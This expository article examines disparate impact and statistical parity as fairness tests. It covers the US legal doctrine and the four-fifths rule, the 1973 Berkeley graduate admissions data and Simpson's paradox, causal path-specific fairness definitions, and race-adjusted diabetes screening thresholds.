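# Disparate impact as a test of fairness when groups differ for justifiable reasons

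## What disparate impact and statistical parity measure

Disparate impact is a term from United States anti-discrimination law. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutrally worded but burdens one protected group, such as a race or sex, more than another without adequate justification. For example, an employer who requires every applicant for a desk job to lift a hundred pounds will turn away more women than men. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of the group they belong to. Computer scientists also apply the term "disparate impact" to the decisions of algorithms, often using it to mean only the ratio between the rates at which two groups get a favorable decision.

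Both uses are based on the idea that if a process gives one group the good outcome much less often than another, something may be wrong with the process. The opposing view is that the groups may differ in something that ought to count, in which case a fair process will produce a gap. Universities, hospitals, banks and police forces have all had this dispute, and much of it depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

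### Rates, gaps and covariates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a decision, whether the decision is welcome (a job, a loan) or not (a police search). *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook on fair machine learning, gives an invented example in which a model selects 22.6% of the men, 14.9% of the women and 10.8% of the non-binary applicants for a job. The raw disparity is the difference between two groups' rates before adjusting for any other factor, here 7.8 percentage points between men and women.

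Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, is the standard that each group should receive the decision at the same rate. With D = 1 for a person who receives the decision and A for the person's group, it requires that

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

for any two groups a and b. The left side reads: the probability of the decision for someone in group a. The formula has no term for whether the person was qualified, needed the service or would have repaid the loan. That omission is a practical attraction. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that parity needs no ground truth, meaning no reliable record of who really had the trait that the decision is about, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason. An auditor with a list of decisions and a list of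 group memberships can check it in a minute.

Neither measure includes the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait or outcome the decision is about, such as having a disease, defaulting on a loan or carrying contraband. The base rate for group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a), where Y = 1 means that a person has the trait or outcome.

A covariate is any measured factor other than group membership that may help explain a decision or an outcome: a test score, say, or an income. Conditional statistical parity is the standard that people alike in a chosen set of legitimate covariates should receive the decision at the same rate in every group. With W for the covariates, it requires that

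P(D = 1 | A = a, W = w) = P(D = 1 | A = b, W = w)

for every value w. *Group Fairness Metrics* illustrates the idea with pay. Suppose women earn less than men on average, and many of them work fewer hours. Equal average incomes would then mean a higher hourly wage for women, so it may be better to compare women and men who work similar hours. Whether hours are a legitimate covariate is a separate matter, which the formula leaves to whoever applies it.

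Conditioning divides a raw disparity into an explained part, which the covariates account for, and an unexplained part, which remains. The remainder need not be smaller than the original gap. In the invented hiring data, the model selects 8.8% of men and 5.1% of women among applicants with the lowest test score, 29.5% and 17.0% in the middle band, and 56.1% and 34.6% at the top. The women in these data actually scored a little better than the men. Had the model selected women at the men's rate within each band, it would have taken 25.1% of them. The unexplained gap is therefore about 10 points, against a raw gap of 7.8. (The bands also get thin quickly. Only 22 non-binary applicants have the top score, and the selection rate for them rests on five people.)

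### The legal test and the metric

The legal doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote a test for it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on job discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive branch, lays out the three steps:

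1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer may then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

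A gap in rates alone does not meet even the first requirement of a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that claimants must tie the gap to a specific practice, because of the "innocent causes that may lead to statistical imbalances" in a work force.

The four-fifths rule is a much cruder tool, a rule of thumb by which US enforcement agencies flag a practice when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. It first appeared in California guidance in 1972, and four federal agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) found no official reason for the 80% figure, only an anecdote that it was a compromise between drafters who wanted 70% and drafters who wanted 90%. The rule was meant to help the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission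 (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sort through up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies wrote that it was "not intended as a legal definition."

The ratio also doesn't account for the number of people involved. An employer who hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, but hiring one more of the women would bring the ratio to 1. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. In a 2021 case that Watkins and Chen describe, a federal court held that an employer could not defeat a claim just by satisfying the four-fifths rule, since other statistical tests were enough to establish the disparity.

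The rule's official standing is now uncertain. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers toward decisions by race. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

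In computer science "disparate impact" often means the ratio and nothing more. Watkins and Chen trace this usage to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, under which a data set has disparate impact if

P(D = 1 | A = minority) / P(D = 1 | A = majority) ≤ 0.8.

The definition keeps only part of the first step of the legal test. It doesn't require identifying a particular practice that causes the gap, and it assumes the comparison group has already been chosen. In court, that choice can be a major part of the dispute. For example, someone arguing that a fire department hires too few women in Brooklyn must first decide whether to compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City, where the applicants come from.

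Watkins and Chen object that the metric grew out of the rule by a series of small substitutions, each of which changed the meaning. Under the Guidelines, agencies would generally regard a low ratio as evidence of a disparate impact, but the metric treats the low ratio as the disparate impact itself. Programmers also apply the metric to any yes-or-no decision, although the Guidelines concerned employment. Finally, the Guidelines compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate, whereas the metric compares the minority with the majority and so never flags a majority that fares worse than a minority.

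Software has spread the confusion further. The documentation for Aequitas, an open-source auditing package, describes any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and applies that range to error rates as well, which the four-fifths rule never covered. Another package, Audit-AI, described the 0.8 ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC." Microsoft's Fairlearn uses neither the name nor the threshold. Feldman and colleagues used the four-fifths figure in their 2015 paper for "notational convenience only," and Watkins and Chen concede that they cannot show how much that paper influenced the toolkits.

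The objection that disparities mislead applies most strongly to statistical parity, because the metric has no step for considering an explanation. A court that follows the three-step test hears the employer's explanation before it finds anyone liable, so disparate impact doctrine already allows for a justified gap. Critics of the doctrine have to object to something else, such as how strong the justification must be or the pressure on employers to adjust their numbers by race before anyone sues. That pressure is the Office of Legal Counsel's main objection.

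### A flawless selector that fails the test

If 30 of the 100 people in Group 1 need a service and 15 of the 100 people in Group 2 need it, a selector that picks exactly those people has selection rates of 30% and 15%. The ratio between them is 0.5, so the selector fails the four-fifths rule even though it made no errors.

For a flawless selector, D equals Y for every person, so the selection rate in each group equals the base rate. Whenever the base rates differ, the selection rates therefore differ too, whatever the particular numbers. To bring the ratio of selection rates closer to 1, the selector must make mistakes. The counts below assume that it still has accurate information about who is in need and makes only as many mistakes as the change requires.

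| Policy | Selected in Group 1 | Selected in Group 2 | Ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick exactly those in need | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | None |
| Add people in Group 2 until the ratio is four-fifths | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 9 served without need |
| Cut Group 1 until the ratio passes four-fifths | 18 | 15 | 0.83 | 12 in need refused |
| Add people in Group 2 until the rates are equal | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 15 served without need |
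| Cut Group 1 until the rates are equal | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 15 in need refused |

If the number of places is fixed at 45, the closest split to parity is 23 and 22. Seven people in Group 1 then go without a service they need, while seven in Group 2 receive it without needing it.

Whether the selections pass also depends on which outcome counts as good, as Watkins and Chen note of the metric in general. Suppose the "service" is a compulsory inspection, so the good outcome is not being selected. The flawless selector leaves out 70% of Group 1 and 85% of Group 2. The ratio is now 0.82, so the same selections pass.

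Perhaps a selector that is merely good, and errs equally often in both groups, could also reach equal rates. Bargh and colleagues show that it cannot, unless the base rates are equal or the selector is worthless. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of people with the trait whom the selector picks, and f the share of people without the trait whom it picks. The group's selection rate is then pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same in both groups, the two selection rates differ by

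(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

This is zero only if the base rates match or if t = f. When t = f, people with and without the trait have the same chance of being selected, as in a lottery. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical bank in which 200 of 2,000 younger mortgage applicants repay on time, a base rate of 0.10, compared with 2,000 of 6,000 established applicants, a base rate of 0.33. In their starting case, the bank's model selects 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not, in both groups. Selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, but the model is no better than random selection at identifying who will repay.

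They recommend examining base rates before relying on statistical parity. The advice is sensible, but checking a base rate requires ground truth, and parity was attractive because ground truth was missing.

### The argument and where it can fail

Stated in premises, the argument against reading unfairness off a gap is short:

1. A gap in selection rates can arise because the selector treats the groups unequally, or because the groups differ in factors that properly bear on the decision.
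2. A comparison of selection rates can come out the same in either case.
3. Therefore a gap in selection rates does not, on its own, show that the process is unfair.

An example confirms Premise 2. Suppose 30 people in each group need the service. The selector serves all 30 in Group 1 but requires extra paperwork from Group 2, and only 15 people there receive it. The rates are 30% and 15% and the ratio is 0.5, as with the flawless selector, but here 15 people go without a service they need because of how the selector treated their group. The two rates alone can't distinguish these cases. A real gap may also result from both a difference in need and unequal treatment.

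A gap can still be useful evidence. Someone who has reason to think unequal treatment is common in a line of business can reasonably be suspicious of a large gap, and *Group Fairness Metrics* recommends further investigation when a group's selection rate is low. The agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule wanted it for much the same purpose.

Equal selection rates can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose the selector picks 15 people in need from each of the original groups, which have 30 people in need in Group 1 and 15 in Group 2. Statistical parity holds exactly, but everyone in need in Group 2 gets the service, while only half of those in need in Group 1 do. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss this difference.

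Most of the controversy concerns premise 1, especially the phrase "factors that properly bear on the decision." Suppose the 30 and the 15 are job applicants who hold a certificate, and the employer hires exactly those people. The employer cites the certificate to explain the gap. That explanation can fail in three ways.

The employer may mismeasure the factor. Perhaps 30 people in each group have the skill, but the certificate exam is in a language that Group 2 reads slowly, and half of its skilled members fail. The employer's files then show base rates of 30% and 15%, although the true rates are equal. The hiring looks flawless only because the employer checks it against the same faulty records it used to hire.

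Or the factor may be irrelevant to the decision. The exam may measure what it claims to measure, while people without the certificate do the job just as well. Conditional statistical parity still holds, because in both groups the employer hires everyone with the certificate and nobody without it. The certificate accounts for the whole gap arithmetically but doesn't justify it.

Finally, the factor may be the product of injustice. Suppose the exam is accurate and the skill is essential, but the schools that teach it refused for years to admit members of Group 2. The employer has applied one relevant standard to everyone. Some people will say that the schools are to blame and that the employer owes the rejected applicants nothing more. Others will say that the employer helps to perpetuate the effects of the exclusion by hiring on exam results that reflect it. A better exam would not settle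 this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the applicants and still differ over who is accountable for the gap.

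## Berkeley graduate admissions in 1973

The University of California, Berkeley received completed applications to its graduate programs from 12,763 people for the fall of 1973. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.78, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the rule covered admissions. The gap was also much too large to explain by chance. If Berkeley had admitted women at the overall rate of 41%, it would have admitted about 280 more.

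Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), who all worked at the university, looked for the source of the gap in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published in the journal *Science*. Their study has become the standard example of a disparity that disappears on inspection. (Many retellings, including *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), add that the gap led to a lawsuit against Berkeley. There was no such lawsuit.)

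Individual departments decided whom to admit, so men and women were compared within each one. Berkeley had 101 graduate departments, according to *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015). Sixteen of them had no women applicants or turned nobody away, which left 85 to compare. Four of the 85 admitted significantly fewer women than they would have if they had accepted both sexes at the same rate, and six admitted significantly fewer men. Even if every department had been impartial, about four of the 85 would have shown a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% level. Ten did, so a few departments may well have favored one sex, but they didn't all favor the same one.

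The authors then pooled the departments. For each department, they compared the number of women admitted with the number it would have admitted at its overall acceptance rate, and they added up the differences. They found "a small but statistically significant bias in favor of women." Some later accounts misreport this result. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), for example, says that most departments had a significant bias in favor of women, when only six did.

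Women were admitted at a lower rate overall because they tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. The easier departments tended to require more undergraduate mathematics, and few women applied to some of them, such as mechanical engineering, where women made up 2% of applicants.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds within several groups disappears or reverses once someone combines them. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900. Berkeley's six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications, show how it works. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from their statistics textbook, give these figures:

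| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and they trailed by only three or four points in the other two. Yet they trailed by about 14 points overall. The reason is that a group's overall rate is an average of its rates in the separate departments, weighted by where its members applied. With W for the department,

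P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(W = w | A = a) × P(D = 1 | A = a, W = w),

where the sum runs over all departments w. About 51% of the men applied to Departments 1 and 2, which admitted more than 60% of applicants. Only 7% of the women did. The other 93% of the women applied to departments that admitted at most 37% of either sex.

Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of these different weights by applying each sex's admission rates to the department mix of all 4,526 applicants. The weighted average is 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's advantage comes from Department 1, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both averages are about 33%. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2022) reanalyzes the same six departments and finds a similar pattern. The correlation between sex and admission was 0.14 in Department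 1, in favor of women, and no more than 0.03 in either direction in Departments 2, 3 and 4.

*Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* adds a thought experiment in which Berkeley receives the same applications but uses a procedure that makes sex discrimination impossible, and each department accepts about the same share of its applicants as before. In the six departments combined, 45.1% of men and 29.5% of women would have gotten in, widening the gap from 14.2 to 15.6 percentage points.

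A similar dispute arose over research grants in the Netherlands. In 2015 Lee and Ellemers concluded that gender bias had lowered women's success rates. Volker and Steenbeek replied the same year that the gap was a case of Simpson's paradox, because it depended on which research areas men and women applied in. *A Guide to Teaching Data Science* (2016) describes a class in which students see the Dutch claim, then work through the Berkeley data before finding the problem in the Dutch figures.

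### Explained and unexplained parts

Computer scientists later turned this reasoning into a general method. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), wanted to stop algorithms from learning discrimination from past decisions. Existing techniques forced the groups' selection rates to be equal, which overcorrects when part of the gap has a good explanation. The authors therefore gave formulas for the explained and unexplained parts of the raw disparity:

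Raw = P(D = 1 | A = m) − P(D = 1 | A = f)

Explained = Σ [P(W = w | A = m) − P(W = w | A = f)] × P*(w)

Unexplained = Raw − Explained

Here m and f stand for men and women, and P*(w) is the rate at which department w would have admitted applicants if it had treated the sexes alike. Nobody can observe that rate, so it is estimated as the average of the department's admission rates for men and for women.

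Suppose an easy department admits 60% of each sex, and a hard one admits 25% of men and 15% of women. Of the men, 80% apply to the easy department. Of the women, 20% do. The overall rates are

Men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%

Women: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%

and the raw disparity is 29 points. The estimated fair rates are 60% in the easy department and 20% in the hard one, so the explained part is

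(0.8 − 0.2) × 60 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 = 24 points.

The remaining 5 points are unexplained. They come from the hard department's lower rate for women.

The split depends on the choice of fair rate. The unexplained part is 8 points if the hard department would have admitted everyone at the men's rate of 25%, and 2 points if it would have used the women's rate of 15%. Žliobaitė and colleagues justify using the average of the two rates with a model in which a biased decision-maker adds a fixed bonus to every man's score and subtracts the same amount from every woman's. The fraction of men this lifts above the cutoff is about the same as the fraction of women it pushes below. They reject the simpler option, the department's combined rate, because a biased department would then look more selective the more women applied.

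For Berkeley's six largest departments, the formula gives a raw disparity of 14.2 points and an explained part of 17.8. The unexplained part is −3.6 points, so women did slightly better than expected from their choice of departments. The unexplained part is about zero if the men's rates are the standard and about −7 if the women's rates are. The size of the advantage for women is therefore uncertain, but none of these standards leaves an overall gap against them.

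The same arithmetic can reveal discrimination that a raw comparison hides. If the application shares in the worked example are swapped, so that 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to the easy department, 51% of women and 32% of men get in. Women appear to have a 19-point advantage, although the hard department still admits them at a rate 10 points below the men's. The formula again leaves an unexplained gap of 5 points against women. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulated admissions data.

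As with conditional statistical parity, someone has to decide separately whether the covariate is legitimate. In US income data that the paper analyzes, a variable recording family relationships explains much of the gap between men and women. Its values include "husband" and "wife," so it largely restates a person's sex. The paper leaves it to lawyers to decide whether such a variable can justify a difference in income. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), a follow-up by Kamiran and Žliobaitė, also relies on the law or on experts in the field to determine which factors count. Adjusting for a factor that does not justify the decision produces a wrong estimate of discrimination, an error called included-variable bias.

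### The committees, the university and the schools

The study is good evidence that Berkeley's admissions committees did not generally reject women because they were women. It is weaker evidence that every committee was fair, because the figures don't include applicants' qualifications. Comparing admission rates within a department is a fair test only if the men and women who applied there were about equally qualified.

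In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht suggest that the women who applied to engineering schools in 1973 may have been more qualified than their peers, since only the most determined women would have applied. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply to a department, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If the department admits half of each sex, the admission rates are equal and there are enough places for every qualified man, but at least 15 qualified women are rejected.

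The same doubt applies to Department 1, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. The committee may have favored women, or the women may have been better candidates. If the women were much better, the committee could even have held them to a higher standard.

Checking this requires data on individual applicants. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, did this at another university, adjusting for applicants' qualifications. In four programs they found no evidence that an applicant's sex affected the decision. Where they did find an advantage, it went to the sex with fewer applicants to the program. In each of Berkeley's six largest departments, the raw admission rate was also higher for the sex with fewer applicants, although most of the differences were small. Committees may have favored the sex with fewer applicants, or people who applied to a department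 dominated by the other sex may have been unusually strong candidates.

The university also had a role in the explained gap. In the worked example, the 24 explained points are the product of a 60-point difference in how often men and women apply to the easy department and a 40-point difference between the two departments' admission rates. Applicants choose where to apply, but admission rates depend partly on how many places each department has, which the university helps decide.

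Berkeley could have narrowed the overall gap without any committee changing how it compared men with women. Suppose the university had moved 100 offers from Departments 1 and 2 to Department 5, and each department had kept the same proportions of men and women among those it admitted. About 53 more women and 53 fewer men would have gotten in, and the gap across the six departments would have fallen from 14.2 points to 9.3. The university may have had good reasons for allocating offers as it did, such as laboratory space, research money or the number of jobs open to graduates, but the admissions figures can't show whether it did.

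Berkeley faced other complaints about its treatment of women. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* (1970) says that the committee had raised the issue the year before, when only 15 women at Berkeley were full professors. That number is relevant to faculty hiring and promotion. It doesn't show that admissions committees discriminated against student applicants, and the complaint could be justified even if student admissions were fair.

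Bickel and colleagues concluded that the gap apparently came from "prior screening at earlier levels of the educational system." In their account, socialization and education steered women toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded, where fewer students finished their degrees and job prospects were often poorer. Retellings often omit this explanation, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out. That paper accepts that the admissions decisions were not biased against women but argues that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what led women and men to choose different departments.

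### Which paths from sex to admission are acceptable

Statisticians disagree about whether department is a confounder or a mediator. Qureshi and colleagues (2016) present Berkeley as a warning about confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them appear related even if neither affects the other. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. But an applicant's choice of department cannot cause their sex, so it does not fit this definition. If sex affects the choice, through schooling or social pressure, and the choice affects the chance of admission, then department is a mediator, a step through which sex influences admission.

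Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading association, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect of sex itself. Adjusting for a mediator therefore makes sense only if the investigator wants to exclude that part of the effect. This is appropriate when asking whether committees treated men and women alike, but not when asking whether being a woman reduced a person's chances of reaching graduate school.

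Causal models make these routes explicit. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a structural causal model as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and from factors outside the model. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect produces a graph, and a causal path is a route that follows the arrows. A simple graph for Berkeley has two paths from sex to admission:

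- sex → admission
- sex → department → admission

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the influence of sex changes along one path and stays the same along the others. Start with the women in the worked example, 24% of whom get in. If the departments apply the men's admission rates to them but they apply where they did before, 32% get in, so the direct path accounts for 8 points. If the women then also spread their applications as the men do, 53% get in, and the path through department accounts for the other 21 points. Making the changes in the opposite order gives 27 points through department and 2 directly. The 24 and 5 points from the averaging method lie exactly halfway between these answers. (All of these figures are causal effects only if the men and women who apply to a department are otherwise comparable.)

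Two proposals in computer science use such graphs to define fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), argue that no criterion based only on the statistical relations among group, features, prediction and outcome can conclusively settle whether a decision is fair. They call a variable "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory. A decision involves unresolved discrimination if some causal path leads from group to decision without passing through a resolving variable. Silvia Chiappa (2019) classifies the paths as fair or unfair in her definition of path-specific counterfactual fairness. A decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had her sex been male along the unfair paths and female along the fair ones.

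Both definitions require someone to classify the variables or paths beforehand. Suppose one analyst treats department as resolving and another does not. The first looks only for a direct effect of sex and finds little sign of one against women at Berkeley. The second also counts the path through department, which accounts for most of the gap. Like the two sides in the certificate example, they can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair.

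The same difficulty arises with other group statistics. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied the fictional people that AI models invent in *Who Should Be Generated?*, and considered whether the makeup of a real occupation should be the standard. They note that this makeup reflects education, barriers to entry and promotion, and discrimination, and that the observed shares can't show which of these causes matter morally.

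A more detailed graph can at least narrow the disagreement about Berkeley. One path might run from sex to personal interests to department, and another from sex to mathematical training to department. Someone could accept the path through interests but reject the one through training if schools had discouraged girls from taking mathematics. But a physics department still has a good reason to require calculus, and the graph doesn't settle whether that reason is enough when the difference in training has an unjust origin.

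## Diabetes screening and the cost of equal rates

Graduate applicants compete for places, so Berkeley could not have admitted more women without turning away some men. By contrast, testing one person for type 2 diabetes deprives nobody else, because the United States could test every adult regularly if that made medical sense. Patients and their doctors also want the same thing, and the disease is more common in some ethnic groups than in others. The argument against statistical parity is strongest under these conditions.

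About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes, which can lead to heart disease, kidney disease and loss of vision. Early treatment can prevent some of this harm. But a test costs money and takes time, and people who don't have the disease get little from it. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of medical experts, recommended screening adults aged 35 to 70 with a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, and the overweight range begins at 25.

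*Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) estimated the BMI at which members of other groups have the same risk as a White adult at that cutoff. It used data from 19,335 adults in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a federal survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The table gives the paper's estimates for 35-year-olds. The last column gives the equivalent starting age for people with a BMI of 25 or more and comes from an American College of Physicians summary, *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022).

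| Group | Share with diabetes at BMI 25 | BMI with equivalent risk | Range for that BMI | Equivalent starting age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 | – | 35 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 | Below 18.5 to 23 | 23 |
| Black | 3.5% | Below 18.5 | Below 18.5 to 23 | 21 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 | Below 18.5 to 24 | 25 |

The ranges are wide, but they all fall below 25. A BMI of 18.5 is the bottom of the normal weight range, so equivalent treatment would mean offering the test to nearly all Black and Hispanic adults from age 35. The main recommendation leaves out people of normal weight. Among those aged 35 to 70, 3.5% of White adults had diabetes, compared with 10.0% of Black adults and 13.0% of Asian adults.

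Applying one BMI and age cutoff to everyone can therefore miss more cases in the groups at higher risk. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening Criteria* tested an earlier version of the recommendation on patients of community health centers. The criteria identified 54.5% of the White patients who went on to develop abnormal blood sugar, but only 37.7% of the Hispanic patients. Minority patients were also less likely to qualify for screening although they needed it more, so a comparison of raw rates would have been a useful warning.

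Official advice now partly accounts for this. USPSTF advises doctors to consider screening high-risk groups at an earlier age, and Asian Americans at a lower BMI. The American Diabetes Association's 2023 criteria, as described in *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, use a BMI cutoff of 23 for Asian Americans and count minority race or ethnicity as a risk factor in overweight adults under 35.

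### The threshold rule

Suppose screening brings a benefit b to a person who has the disease and imposes a cost c on everyone who takes the test. If a person's risk of having the disease is r, the expected net benefit of the test is

rb − c

which is positive when

r > c/b.

A person's group doesn't appear in this formula. Knowing the group may help a doctor estimate r, but the same cutoff for estimated risk applies to everyone, which makes this a threshold rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a benefit 50 times the cost, which puts the cutoff at 2%.

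For diabetes, researchers generally use a cutoff of 1.5%, which implies that finding a case is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. The cutoff comes from the risk at which White adults already become eligible for screening under the official recommendation, and the true value of b is uncertain. USPSTF found two randomized trials of screening, with about 25,000 participants in total. Neither found a fall in deaths over roughly ten years, although that may have been too short to detect one. The right cutoff could therefore be well above 1.5%. But the case for a common cutoff depends only on b and c being about the same in each group, not on the cutoff's exact level.

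In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 400 people in Group 1 and 250 in Group 2 are above the cutoff. The threshold rule gives screening rates of 40% and 25%, a ratio of 0.625, which would fail the four-fifths rule. To equalize the rates with the same 650 tests, doctors would have to test 325 people in each group. They would miss 75 people in Group 1 who should have the test and test 75 people in Group 2 at a net loss.

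To see the size of the loss, suppose a test costs $100 and finding a case is worth $5,000, so the cutoff is 2%. Suppose also that the 75 people who miss out have an average risk of 3% and the 75 extra people have an average risk of 1%. Then

Each person in Group 1 who misses a test loses 0.03 × $5,000 − $100 = $50

Each extra person tested in Group 2 loses $100 − 0.01 × $5,000 = $50

and the total loss is $7,500. The same number of tests finds 1.5 fewer cases on average, and neither group gains anything in exchange.

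In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the federal survey data to estimate each person's diabetes risk from age, BMI and race or ethnicity. They found that 93% of Asian adults, 90% of Hispanic adults, 88% of Black adults and 76% of White adults had an estimated risk above 1.5%. (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, using a somewhat smaller sample from the same survey, put the Asian and White shares at 81% and 69%.) The White rate is 0.82 times the Asian rate, so these rates pass the four-fifths rule but violate exact parity.

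Screening the riskiest 85% of every group would equalize screening rates, but doctors would have to hold the groups to different standards, with a risk cutoff of about 2.5% for Asian adults and 1% for White adults. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would go without a test, while a White patient with a 1.2% risk would get one.

### Calibration and parity

A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, at the rate the score states, in every group. Of the Asian patients with a score of 2%, about 2% should have diabetes, and the same should be true of the White patients. With S for the score, this means that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. The base rate in group a is then

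P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(S = s | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a)

= Σ P(S = s | A = a) × s

and the last line is simply the group's average score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe equal average scores as a version of statistical parity. Calibrated scores can meet that standard only if the groups have equal base rates. (The paper's well-known theorem concerns a different conflict, between calibration and equal average scores among people who have the trait and among people who don't.)

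In the sample that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, 11% of Asian adults and 9% of White adults had diabetes, so the two groups' average calibrated scores must differ by two percentage points. Better data wouldn't remove the difference, because adding covariates can spread the scores out but leaves each group's average at its base rate. Making the averages equal would require giving some patients a misleading estimate of their risk.

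Parity in decisions is a slightly looser requirement. Suppose half of each group is above the cutoff, with an average risk of 10% in one group and 6% in the other, and everyone else has a risk of 1%. The base rates are 5.5% and 3.5%, yet a single cutoff selects half of each group. This equality is a coincidence, and a small change in either group's risks would usually end it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense, no policy that is best for patients satisfies statistical parity.

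### The wider critique and its limits

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening in a broader argument against formal definitions of fairness. When everyone agrees on the costs and benefits, and one person's test doesn't affect anyone else, the threshold rule is best for each patient and for the population. Forcing equal rates can then only make some people worse off. In their view, a difference in rates reflects how risk is distributed within each group more than it reflects the quality of the decisions, a problem known as infra-marginality. They recommend judging a policy by its consequences for people rather than by whether it satisfies a formula.

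The argument is convincing for diabetes, but it relies on conditions that often fail.

The most common problem is a shortage of tests. Suppose there are only 300 tests for the 650 people above the cutoff. Doctors who want to find the most cases will raise the cutoff until 300 people remain, and the other 350 will miss a test that would have been worth having. Moving some tests from Group 1 to Group 2 would still find fewer cases, but the people in Group 2 who received them would now benefit, whereas the extra people tested in Group 2 when tests were plentiful were worse off. Equal rates therefore have some benefit when tests are scarce, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it justifies finding fewer cases.

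Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated program that pays for rides to court for people who could be jailed for missing a court date. In the simulated city, as in Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the most efficient policy gives Black residents about 30% of the rides and gets 730 more people to court, compared with 710 more if Black residents receive half of the rides. Of the 144 Americans surveyed, 19% preferred the most efficient policy. The most popular choice was to divide the rides in proportion to the population, which was half Black and half White.

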